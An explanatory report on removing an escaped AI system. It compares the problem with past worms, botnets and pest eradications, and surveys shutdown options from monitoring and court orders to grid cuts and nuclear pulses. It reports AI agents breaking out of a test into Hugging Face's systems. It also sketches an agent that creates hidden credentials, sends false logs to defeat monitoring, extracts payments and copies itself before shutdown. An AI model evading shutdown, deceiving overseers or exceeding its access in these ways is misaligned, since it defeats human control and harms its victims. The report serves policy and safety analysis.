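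Once the search has begun, time can favour the defenders. They can study captured copies, fix the flaws that let the system in and warn other hosts. Their models keep improving, while the escaped model doesn't improve unless it can retrain itself or switch to a better one. Closed models are also better at hacking than open ones, which mostly helps the defenders, provided that the companies share those models with the people who need them. And defenders can work openly and get help from courts, police and chip suppliers, whereas an escaped system has to deceive or pay most of the people it deals with.

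They also have far more compute. Running 10,000 agents would cost an escaped system about $350,000 a day at October's rental prices, with thirty agents sharing each copy of a trillion-parameter model. OpenAI has already devoted that many agents to a single mathematics problem. If a developer could put even a fraction of that number to work on finding and shutting down copies, removals could keep pace with the population, and the limit of 50 copies a week would no longer apply. In July, AI cut an analysis at Hugging Face from several days to hours, which suggests that this is realistic for part of the work.

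More aggressive uses of AI exist only as proposals. Gruetzemacher discusses two by RAND researcher Vermeer. One is a hunter-killer AI that would track down and delete the escaped system. The other, "digital vermin", would spread quickly through computers and compete with the escaped system for computing resources, which might also expose it. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the system it was hunting, in which case its owners might lose control of it too. He would use both mainly for cleanup, once people had cut off the servers and networks the escaped system relied on, because neither can cut these off directly.

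The defenders' larger total compute is also less useful than it seems, because it is split among many organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that once a self-replicating population is loose, no single party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. A company with 10,000 agents ready to remove copies can't lawfully send them into other people's servers without permission, and the copies there keep running while it asks.

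Sienicki and Sienicki describe the contest as a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people and institutions can oversee and interrupt them. They caution that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may have enough margin to absorb it. A constant gap is not necessarily safe either. For an escaped system, the margin depends on whether responders can still remove copies faster than new ones appear.

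Defenders benefit from delay when they know about the escape, the AI's copies share features that make them identifiable, and they remove copies faster than new ones appear. Delay helps the AI while nobody has noticed the escape, or when more businesses come to depend on the AI each month. General progress in AI strengthens both sides, and who benefits more depends partly on how quickly people install security fixes.

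## What do computer worms, botnets and invasive species show about late eradication?

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Defenders have been fighting worms on the internet since 1988, and have removed some within days but never fully eliminated others. Governments have been trying to eradicate weeds and insects for much longer, and a few kept good records of the effort it took. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether delay makes an escaped AI harder to remove.

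### Two worms that stopped quickly

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. He wanted it to spread widely without slowing anything down, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. Because a defender could have faked a "yes", Morris made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He underestimated how often the worm would check, and copies piled up until many machines crashed, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against conviction.

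Morris saw what was happening and contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m., about ten and a half hours after the release. The warning explained how to stop the worm, but the network was clogged and the message was delayed. According to *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis of the worm by a group at MIT, it took 20 hours to get past one relay computer and another six to reach MIT. By then, programmers at Berkeley had worked out and posted fixes.

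GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) reports that many sites disconnected to protect themselves from the worm, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. Even so, most sites were clean within two days. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers was extrapolated from a guess by MIT staff that the worm had reached 10% of their own machines. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate and put the total cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

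The clean-up was quick partly because a copy of the worm disappeared whenever its computer shut down. Neighbouring machines could reinfect a computer after it restarted, as MIT's Statistics Center found when it tried to clear its own computers, but a restart combined with a fix was enough. It also helped that the people who ran the affected machines included many of the country's best programmers.

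WannaCry was far larger and stopped even sooner. On 12 May 2017 it began locking the files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and related services. The British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million.

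That evening a security researcher registered a web address he had found in the worm's code. WannaCry tried to contact this address before locking any files, and shut itself down if it got an answer. The researcher didn't know this when he registered the address, according to his own account, MalwareTech's *How to accidentally stop a global cyber attacks* (2017). He thinks the check was a botched defence against people like him. Some of the isolated computers that researchers use to study malware answer every web request, so an answer from an address that doesn't exist suggests that the worm is running on one of them. Once the address was registered, every copy that could reach it got an answer and shut down.

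The switch didn't unlock files that WannaCry had already locked, and it couldn't protect a computer whose firewall blocked the address. Within three days, a version with a different address was circulating. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that Check Point registered that address too, and that about one machine a second then contacted it. If the new version had left out the check, there would have been no address to register. The National Audit Office reports that by mid-September officials had found another 92 organisations contacting the original address, though some may have done so as part of their security work.

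The number of copies alone does not explain how hard recovery was in either case. WannaCry had infected perhaps a hundred times as many machines as the Morris worm when one person stopped most of the damage by registering a single domain name. This worked because nearly all the copies had the same weakness and somebody could exploit it remotely.

### Conficker: contained but not removed

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw it used. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January. At first, the worm did little except spread and check for instructions. Each day, every infected machine calculated the same list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them, so the worm's author needed to register only one to take command of millions of computers.

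Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could register the addresses first. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a volunteer group to do this every day. The group had to register every address, because the worm's author needed only one that they had missed.

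In March 2009 they missed three through human error, which let the author update nearly a million machines to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking in all those countries, and mostly managed it. In April the author used the updated machines to install fake antivirus software, which close to a million people paid for, and then apparently gave up.

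A year after Conficker's release, its first two versions were still on an estimated five to thirteen million computers. Members of the working group thought they had kept the worm's author from using most of these machines, but their assessments of the effort to clean them included "absolute failure". The Rendon Group gives no total cost, since most of the work was unpaid. Members described burnout, and some national registries eventually stopped cooperating.

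*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked Conficker in 62 countries, using records of infected machines contacting the captured addresses. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after defenders began capturing the addresses, because the worm needed no instructions to spread and continued until it ran short of vulnerable machines. Infections in the median country then fell by 37% a year, but nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected six years after the defenders' effort began.

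A decline of 37% a year halves the number of infections about every eighteen months. At that rate, one million infected machines would take roughly thirty years to fall to one.

Six of the countries had national centres that helped internet providers and their customers remove such infections, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster than the rest. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims were apparently less likely than other people to replace their computers. Two North American providers said that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

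Providers may also have decided that a worm without a master wasn't worth the expense. That was short-sighted, because a machine open to Conficker was open to other malware too. About 15% of the internet addresses that showed signs of GameoverZeus, a more dangerous infection, also showed signs of Conficker. (The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the two day by day, which reduces the errors caused by changing addresses.)

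### Why seizing the servers leaves the machines infected

A botnet's hijacked computers usually receive commands from servers. Police can seize a server with a court order and the help of the company that hosts it. But the malware stays on the hijacked computers, which belong to thousands or millions of people, and keeps trying to contact its operators. If the operators recover an old address or reach the machines by another route, they can regain control.

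The Srizbi botnet sent a large share of the world's spam in 2008. After it lost its servers, the security firm FireEye registered the addresses that the infected machines would try next. The Rendon Group reports that FireEye could afford to do this for only about two weeks, and then the operators took the botnet back.

Police went further with Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. According to the US Department of Justice, Emotet infected more than 1.6 million machines in the ten months before police from eight countries seized its servers in January 2021. Cleaning up a single infection could cost a local government up to $1 million. The police used Emotet's own update system to send the infected machines a new version, which removed itself on 25 April. They could do this because they controlled the servers from which Emotet accepted updates.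 The Conficker working group could not send a removal command through the addresses it had captured, because Conficker's author had used encryption to prevent anyone else from giving orders to the infected machines.

Emotet returned in November 2021. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of it on computers TrickBot already controlled, so Emotet's operators didn't need their old machines. Black Lotus Labs, a security research group, counted about 130,000 infections in roughly the first four months, a much slower pace than before the seizure. The operation had therefore done lasting damage to Emotet, but people who had the code and a partner willing to help were still at large.

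Ife, Shen and colleagues studied takedowns of three other malware operations in 2015 and 2016, and call the success of such takedowns mixed. More recent takedowns put more effort into helping victims. When police acted against the Rhadamanthys password-stealing malware in November 2025, they obtained records of more than 525,000 infections. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* describes how the organisation passed on parts of these records so that defenders could find and clean the infected machines.

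Telling people about an infection may achieve little unless they have a reason to act. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* reports a trial with 220 customers of an internet provider whose household devices were infected with Mirai, a worm that targets devices such as cameras and routers. Warning customers by email had no observable effect. When the provider also cut customers off from most of the internet until they dealt with the infection, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Mirai is fairly easy to remove, since it normally disappears when the device restarts. Still, the trial suggests that Conficker lasted so long partly because nobody made its victims remove it.

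### How the size of an infestation affects eradication

The best figures on delay come from Californian weeds. Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002), in *When Is Eradication of Exotic Pest Plants a Realistic Goal?*, examined 53 infestations of 18 species that the state's agriculture department had tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. They grouped them by the area over which the weed had spread when work began:

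| Area at the start (hectares) | Eradicated | Still in progress | Average hours of work, eradicated | Average hours of work, still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | None | 42,751 |

The department had eradicated 16 of the 22 infestations that covered a hectare or less, but only three of the 13 that covered between 101 and 1,000 hectares. It had eradicated none of the four largest, despite spending an average of more than 42,000 hours on each, about twenty years of full-time work for one person. Rejmánek and Pitcairn concluded that eradicating a weed from more than 1,000 hectares was very unlikely with realistic resources.

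These figures are strong for a small sample, but they measure area rather than delay. Some infestations may have been small because the plant spread slowly or grew somewhere unsuitable, which would also have made it easier to remove. The eradications still in progress have not necessarily failed. The three successes between 101 and 1,000 hectares took only slightly more work on average than those in the next smaller group, so they may have been unusually easy.

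Much of the work of eradicating a weed is searching. A team has to check all the ground the weed may have reached, including the bare patches between plants, and come back for years because seeds can survive in the soil. One plant the team misses can restart the infestation.

### The screwworm

The New World screwworm had spread over far more than 1,000 hectares when people eradicated it from North America. It is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, and it used to kill large numbers of cattle across the southern United States. The American entomologist Edward Knipling realised that the fly was vulnerable because the female usually mates only once. If she mates with a sterile male, her eggs don't hatch. The US government therefore bred the flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aircraft.

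If there are N wild females, as many wild males, and S sterile males that compete equally for mates, the share of matings that produce young is N / (N + S). If each fertile mating would produce g daughters that survive to breed, the next generation has

gN × N / (N + S)

wild females. Suppose there are a million wild females, g is 5, and the factory releases nine million sterile males in every generation. The wild population falls to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500 and 50, and after that it dies out. The same release becomes more effective each time because the sterile males outnumber the wild ones by more. Pulling weeds or hunting for copies of an AI gets harder toward the end instead.

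A trial on the Caribbean island of Curaçao succeeded in 1954, and Florida was free of the fly by 1959, at a cost of roughly $10 million. Elsewhere in the United States, flies kept arriving from Mexico, with more than 95,000 cases in 1972, so the United States worked with its southern neighbours to push the fly back. Mexico was free of it by 1991 and Panama by 2006. The programme maintained a barrier of sterile flies across the narrow land in Panama near the Colombian border, which was much cheaper than defending the whole southern US border.

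The barrier held for well over a decade, but in 2023 Panama had more than 6,500 cases, compared with about 25 in a normal year. The fly spread north through Central America, helped by people moving infested cattle, and reached Mexico in November 2024. By September 2025 there was a case less than 70 miles from the US border. The Mexican factory that had once produced around 500 million sterile flies a week had closed years earlier, and the remaining one in Panama could produce about 100 million. The US government announced a $750 million plan that included a new factory in Texas to produce up to 300 million more.

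Acting early worked better in North Africa. The fly turned up in Libya in 1988, probably in imported livestock, and there were more than 12,000 cases in 1990. An international programme flew in sterile flies from Mexico, and cases fell to six in 1991. The infestation was still confined to one part of the country, with no other population nearby to replace the flies that died out. The programme also had a working sterile-fly factory, which the Americans of the 1950s had to build and the countries fighting the fly in 2024 had partly lost.

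### The Collingridge dilemma

The Libyan authorities knew from the start that the screwworm was dangerous. With a new technology, people may learn of the danger only when the technology is already widespread. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else has adapted to it that changing the technology is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

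Worms and weeds are hard to remove for a different reason. Conficker survived because its victims were scattered and indifferent. Removing it harmed no one, since nobody had reorganised a business around it. Cars are easy to find but would be hard to get rid of, because people have built suburbs, jobs and supply chains that depend on them. The dilemma therefore applies best to the entrenched AI that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, and to an escaped AI mainly in the early stages, when operators have to decide whether odd behaviour justifies an expensive shutdown. OpenAI's staff faced this choice on 27 June and let the run continue.

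Collingridge thought late control was possible, but he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes would be easy to correct, because people will make mistakes about any new technology. Countries removed lead from petrol after decades of dependence on it, although the last one didn't stop selling leaded petrol for cars until 2021, about a century after it was introduced. But drivers could switch to another fuel, and the worst the oil companies could do was lobby against the change.

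### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Worms, botnets and invasive species could not think about how to survive. The Morris worm used the same few flaws throughout, so fixing them stopped it, whereas OpenAI's agents found a new way out within two days of getting a rebuilt server. The closest match to an escaped AI is Conficker in early 2009, when a human author was watching the defenders and rewriting the worm in response. The author needed weeks to produce each major version, and a capable AI might need much less time. The slow clean-up that Asghari and colleagues measured came after the author had given up, so it shows how long removal can take even when nothing resists.

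An escaped AI could also lack the central point of failure that some botnets had. Emotet's machines received commands from servers that police could seize, and the July agents similarly depended on a model running at OpenAI. If each copy of an AI had its own weights and could make its own decisions, seizing one server would remove only one copy. The copies could also pay or persuade people to host them, which an invasive species such as the screwworm can't do.

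The physical needs of a large model suggest that it would be easier to eradicate than a worm. Conficker stayed hidden partly by using little of a computer's processing power or network connection, and it could run on almost any unpatched Windows machine. A trillion-parameter model can run on far fewer machines, and somebody is likely to notice if the bill for them goes unpaid. In the terms of the weed study, its habitat is small and mostly has owners who know what is on it. Stored weights can persist like seeds in the soil, but they can't start running by themselves.

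Small models on household devices have much less of this disadvantage. They could run on the same kinds of neglected machines where Conficker persisted, and could also look for new flaws when someone fixed an old one. Removing them would probably take longer than removing botnets has.

Defenders would presumably try much harder against an escaped AI than internet providers did against an abandoned worm, and the Mirai trial shows how much pressure on the owners of infected machines can help. But defenders' effort may depend on people staying frightened. If responders cut an AI off from its money and most of its hardware, and the few remaining copies did nothing alarming for several years, the companies hosting them might decide, as internet providers did with Conficker, that cleaning up wasn't worth the cost.

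These cases are also a biased sample, because people study the outbreaks that became large. Many worms and plants never spread far enough for anyone to record them. Rejmánek and Pitcairn's figures are less biased because they include infestations smaller than a tennis court, where eradication usually succeeded.

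## Can an AI on known hardware be switched off by order?

Suppose investigators trace an escaped AI to a data centre in the United States, and nobody has managed to stop it through software. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut off the data centre's electricity.

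The paper covers only American authority over the places where frontier models, the most capable ones, run for their users. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so these places are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than the sites where models are trained. Colgan and colleagues also assume that the AI can't quickly set itself up elsewhere. They think shutting it down is unlikely to work if it can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

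### Six responses, from monitoring to a power cut

They arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily, revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
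| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
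| 6. Disconnect the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses compute outside the United States |

Companies are working mainly on the first three. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. METR spent three weeks attacking the same system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

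OpenAI aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the half-hour its staff now have to rule out a false alarm. Salesforce promises that its kill order will work even if an agent tries to evade it. That may be true of the accounts and credentials a customer manages through Salesforce, but an agent with an account elsewhere could keep using that account.

Several of the six responses could fail for the same reason. If each of the first four failed independently one time in five, all four would fail together in one case in 625. If there were also a 5% chance that the AI had taken over the accounts and monitoring that all four depend on, the chance of losing all four would rise to slightly above 5%, more than thirty times as high.

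Colgan and colleagues make the same point without numbers. A power cut becomes relevant if the developer is unwilling or unable to act, if its own credentials and monitoring have been turned against it, or if people can't agree in time that control is lost. A capable AI could cause any of these by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard simultaneous failure as something an adversarial AI would try to cause, rather than as a coincidence.

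### An agent on leased machines

Their main example is a mid-sized firm that sells cyber operations. The firm licenses a closed frontier model and trains it further for this work. It runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation centre, a building where many customers rent space, power and network connections. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

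Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

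Most of these abilities have some precedent in OpenAI's July incident, but the imaginary agent uses them together for weeks, which is much harder.

Once the firm believes the accusation, it can ask the colocation centre to switch off the machines it leases, which should take minutes. But the firm would be slow to believe it, because outsiders would be accusing its product of robbing hospitals while every record the firm could check looked normal. The victims' records could help show what happened, since the agent wouldn't control all of them. If the firm still refused, somebody would have to convince a judge to order the shutdown.

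Officials would also have to find the right machines. Colgan and colleagues identify this difficulty as one of five reasons a shutdown order could fail, along with backup power and several legal and institutional uncertainties. A victim often sees only the address of another hijacked computer and has to ask its owner where the commands came from. In July, this kind of tracing took a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

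### Why a data centre keeps running without the grid

Engineers design data centres to survive power cuts. Batteries take over at once and power the site until diesel generators start. According to the economics blog MishTalk, many sites also monitor the grid for disturbances, switch to their own supply automatically, and stay disconnected until grid power is steady. If a utility cut power to such a building to stop an AI, the backup supply would start and keep the AI running.

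This has happened several times in Northern Virginia, which has the country's leading cluster of data centres. In July 2024 a transmission line failed and about 70 data centres dropped off the grid, according to the finance blog Awesome Capital (2026). *Data Centers and Outages* (Gottlieb) puts the lost demand at 1,500 megawatts. In February 2025 about 40 data centres switched to backup generators after a fault on a high-voltage line. Together they had been using under 2,000 megawatts, as much power as more than a million homes.

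The largest of these events, near Washington, moved 3,100 megawatts onto backup supplies in about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. Lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago. An order to disconnect several big sites at once could therefore endanger the grid, and grid operators might insist on disconnecting them in stages.

Backup power can also last far longer than an AI would need to copy itself elsewhere. Gottlieb recounts that a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days. If the network connection still worked, an AI could send out a one-terabyte model about thirty times in three days at one gigabit a second.

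Cutting the grid connection is also imprecise. A trillion-parameter model on sixteen H100 chips needs two servers, which together draw up to about 20 kilowatts. That is a thousandth of the power drawn by a 20-megawatt data centre, so nearly all the computing threatened by an outage would belong to other customers, possibly including hospitals.

Unlike the utility, the data centre's own staff can switch off one customer's machines and leave the rest running, and they control the batteries and generators as well as the grid connection. A court order is therefore more useful when addressed to the data centre's operator than to the utility. Colgan and colleagues call disconnecting the grid "at best a weak backstop" and think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms don't act voluntarily.

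Some new sites may lack even that backstop. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) reports that by October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of gas plants that would supply data centres without a grid connection. Developers may never build many of these plants. But *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt off-grid project that Amazon is developing in West Texas, and one of about 2 gigawatts by Microsoft and the oil company Chevron 30 miles away. At such a site, officials would have no utility to call, so they would have to stop the gas supply or get the operator to shut down the plant.

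### What American officials can order

American law does allow disconnecting large electricity users for some purposes. In June 2025 Texas told its regulators to set standards for disconnecting them, including data centres, during grid emergencies, according to Particle News' *States and grid operators advance emergency cutoffs for AI data centers*. PJM, which runs a power market across 13 states including Virginia, proposed not guaranteeing service to some new data centres in an emergency. Federal regulators have been less willing to single out data centres. In October 2026 they rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden when electricity is short, according to Kyrylenko's *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (2026).

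All these measures address electricity shortages. Lawmakers did not have in mind a building that draws its normal amount of power while software inside it attacks people thousands of miles away. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) also stresses this gap.

Under the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency. Since 2015, the Secretary has also been able to order measures to protect the grid once the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a cyberattack. An AI that was breaking into utilities might justify such a declaration. But the orders have to protect the grid, and using them to switch off a customer's computers would be new and could be contested.

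In urgent cases, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, sometimes before hearing from the other side. Somebody still has to bring the case, show what the AI is doing, and name the people and machines the order should cover. Heatmap warns that the AI might copy itself in the meantime, which might take only a few hours.

The federal government has at least shown that it can make a developer switch off a model abruptly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement, in events that University of Surrey researchers call unprecedented. According to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, the government forced Anthropic to turn off Claude Mythos and Fable for fear that people would use them as weapons, and Britain lost access without warning. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models itself and obeyed. In the example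 of the mid-sized firm, the agent would have kept running even if the developer had obeyed just as promptly.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on 23 July to give the government a clearer power over developers (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down.

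The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use those means after determining that a serious incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to comply in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the government would verify the shutdown.

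A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The maximum fine is more than fourteen times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers, which makes $500 million a year from the technology, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of a company that makes $50 billion a year, so it would burden the largest developers least.

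The mid-sized firm can stop the agent, but it is probably too small for the bill to cover. The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of compute to develop, and to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The developer in the example might well meet both tests, but it can't control the agent. The Secretary could change these definitions by rule, but would have to consider the burden on small businesses.

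The bill's treatment of testing is another weakness. A "covered incident" has to happen outside structured testing, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could answer that the test was still running. The two sides could be arguing during an emergency about whether the bill applies, even in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents as a reason to pass the bill.

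Colgan and colleagues say that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to stop it. This criticism is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to build and maintain a working off switch. But if that switch failed, the bill would give officials no new power over the data centre, the network or the electricity supply.

On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu was still pressing Congress to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By then, California, New York and Illinois had passed their own AI laws on oversight, transparency and accountability. Moran had introduced a separate bill that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. These reports would help the government learn from an escape, but seven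 days is a long time to wait if the AI is still running.

### Why the British government rejected a kill switch

Britain has debated a shutdown power that would also cover data centres. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it as an amendment to a cyber security bill, working with the campaign group ControlAI. More than ten MPs from several parties backed him, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Under UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency".

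Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The British government rejected the idea of a kill switch for dangerous AI on 11 September. The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Parliament could still consider the proposal, but the government's opposition made it unlikely to become law, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worries about superintelligent AI,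 also thought the switch would do little to protect people in Britain, because the danger would come from systems created in the United States.

Both objections are about AI that runs abroad. They are good reasons for Britain not to rely on such a switch, but they don't apply to an escaped copy on a server in Slough. A minister who could give the building's operator there a direct order might save the hours or days needed to go to court. The power would be more useful if other countries had it too, since there might be other copies in Frankfurt.

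A better objection is that switching off a data centre could harm everyone else who depends on it. The amendment partly addresses this by allowing a minister to target individual AI systems, provided the operator can tell which machines those systems are using. But it leaves the working details to later regulations, so Colgan and colleagues' complaint applies more to the amendment than to the American bill.

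Small sites could also be a problem. An amendment from Baroness Kidron, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would allow a data centre of any size to meet the bill's threshold if the regulator thought an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life. That might bring in a small site that hosted an important service. A site that mattered only because an escaped AI had rented servers there would be harder to identify in advance.

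In October the government proposed a different power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspectors might discover that a company's off switch didn't work, which would be valuable before an incident, but someone would still need the authority to order its use during one.

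### Would officials wait for permission?

Colgan and colleagues accept that if an AI threatened civilisation, people might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles to stopping it. They argue for planning a power shutdown with a less extreme situation in mind, in which a moderately capable AI is running somewhere identifiable and no developer can shut down the software.

Even then, most shutdowns probably wouldn't need an order. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both stopped their own agents in July without one. Data-centre operators' contracts often let them suspend customers who break the law, and an operator would have good reason to cooperate if the FBI told it that a customer's software was robbing hospitals. Colgan and colleagues' conclusion about the law is therefore more worrying for cases where somebody refuses or the evidence is disputed than for shutdowns in general.

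Ignoring the law also wouldn't solve the practical problems. If a utility broke the rules to cut off a building's power, the building's generators would keep running. Police could enter with an engineer and shut off both the grid supply and the generators, but officials would first have to find the building that housed the machines.

Timing is the harder problem. A shutdown does the most good before the AI has copied itself, when there may be little visible harm, but people become more willing to act without permission as the harm becomes more obvious. On 27 June OpenAI's staff let the run continue even though they had full authority over their own machines. A utility manager with weaker evidence, no clear authority and a possible lawsuit from the customer would probably hesitate longer.

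The AI Kill Switch Act would reduce this hesitation for the companies it covers, because an order would take effect at once, before any appeal. Elsewhere, an AI that understood how people make these decisions could keep its thefts small enough to look like ordinary crime, and officials normally wait for a judge before acting on ordinary crime.

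## What could be done about copies spread across the world?

If an escaped AI has copies on rented servers in a dozen countries, on hijacked company machines, and on household devices without their owners' knowledge, no single operator or court can reach more than a few of them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what governments might need in such an emergency. They think shutting down an AI that runs only in data centres is fairly simple. If it has spread to personal computers, they think tracking it down could be "effectively impossible", and they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. They suggest further research into options such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area.

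*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines whether three measures would work against an escaped AI: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI that would fight the escaped one. Vermeer chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumes that the AI is spreading globally and that catastrophe is imminent, so he considers measures that nobody would accept for a lesser threat. He complained to Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how effective they would be.

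### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear warhead exploding high above the Earth sends out a burst of electromagnetic energy. The first and fastest part of the burst creates a voltage in any wire it reaches. This part peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, so a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts and longer wires pick up more. Even 500 volts can destroy the small components connected to the antenna.

Each explosion would affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attackers would have to space the explosions out, because each one disturbs the layer of atmosphere that produces the pulse. Nobody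 knows how long the gaps would have to be, and the AI could use that time to prepare.

Buildings also weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it about tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Large data centres may be especially well shielded, so the attack could ruin electronics in nearby houses but leave the AI's best hardware working. The attack might still bring down the grid, but data centres, unlike most homes, have generators.

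Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. People would also lose much of their own power, computing and communications, so the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt their ability to keep fighting. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. He concludes that a pulse may not be viable. If officials can identify particular targets, he would rather they cut power to a group of data centres or a region.

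### Shutting down the internet

Governments could try to stop the copies from spreading further and working together by shutting down the internet. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt a shutdown, which governments could combine.

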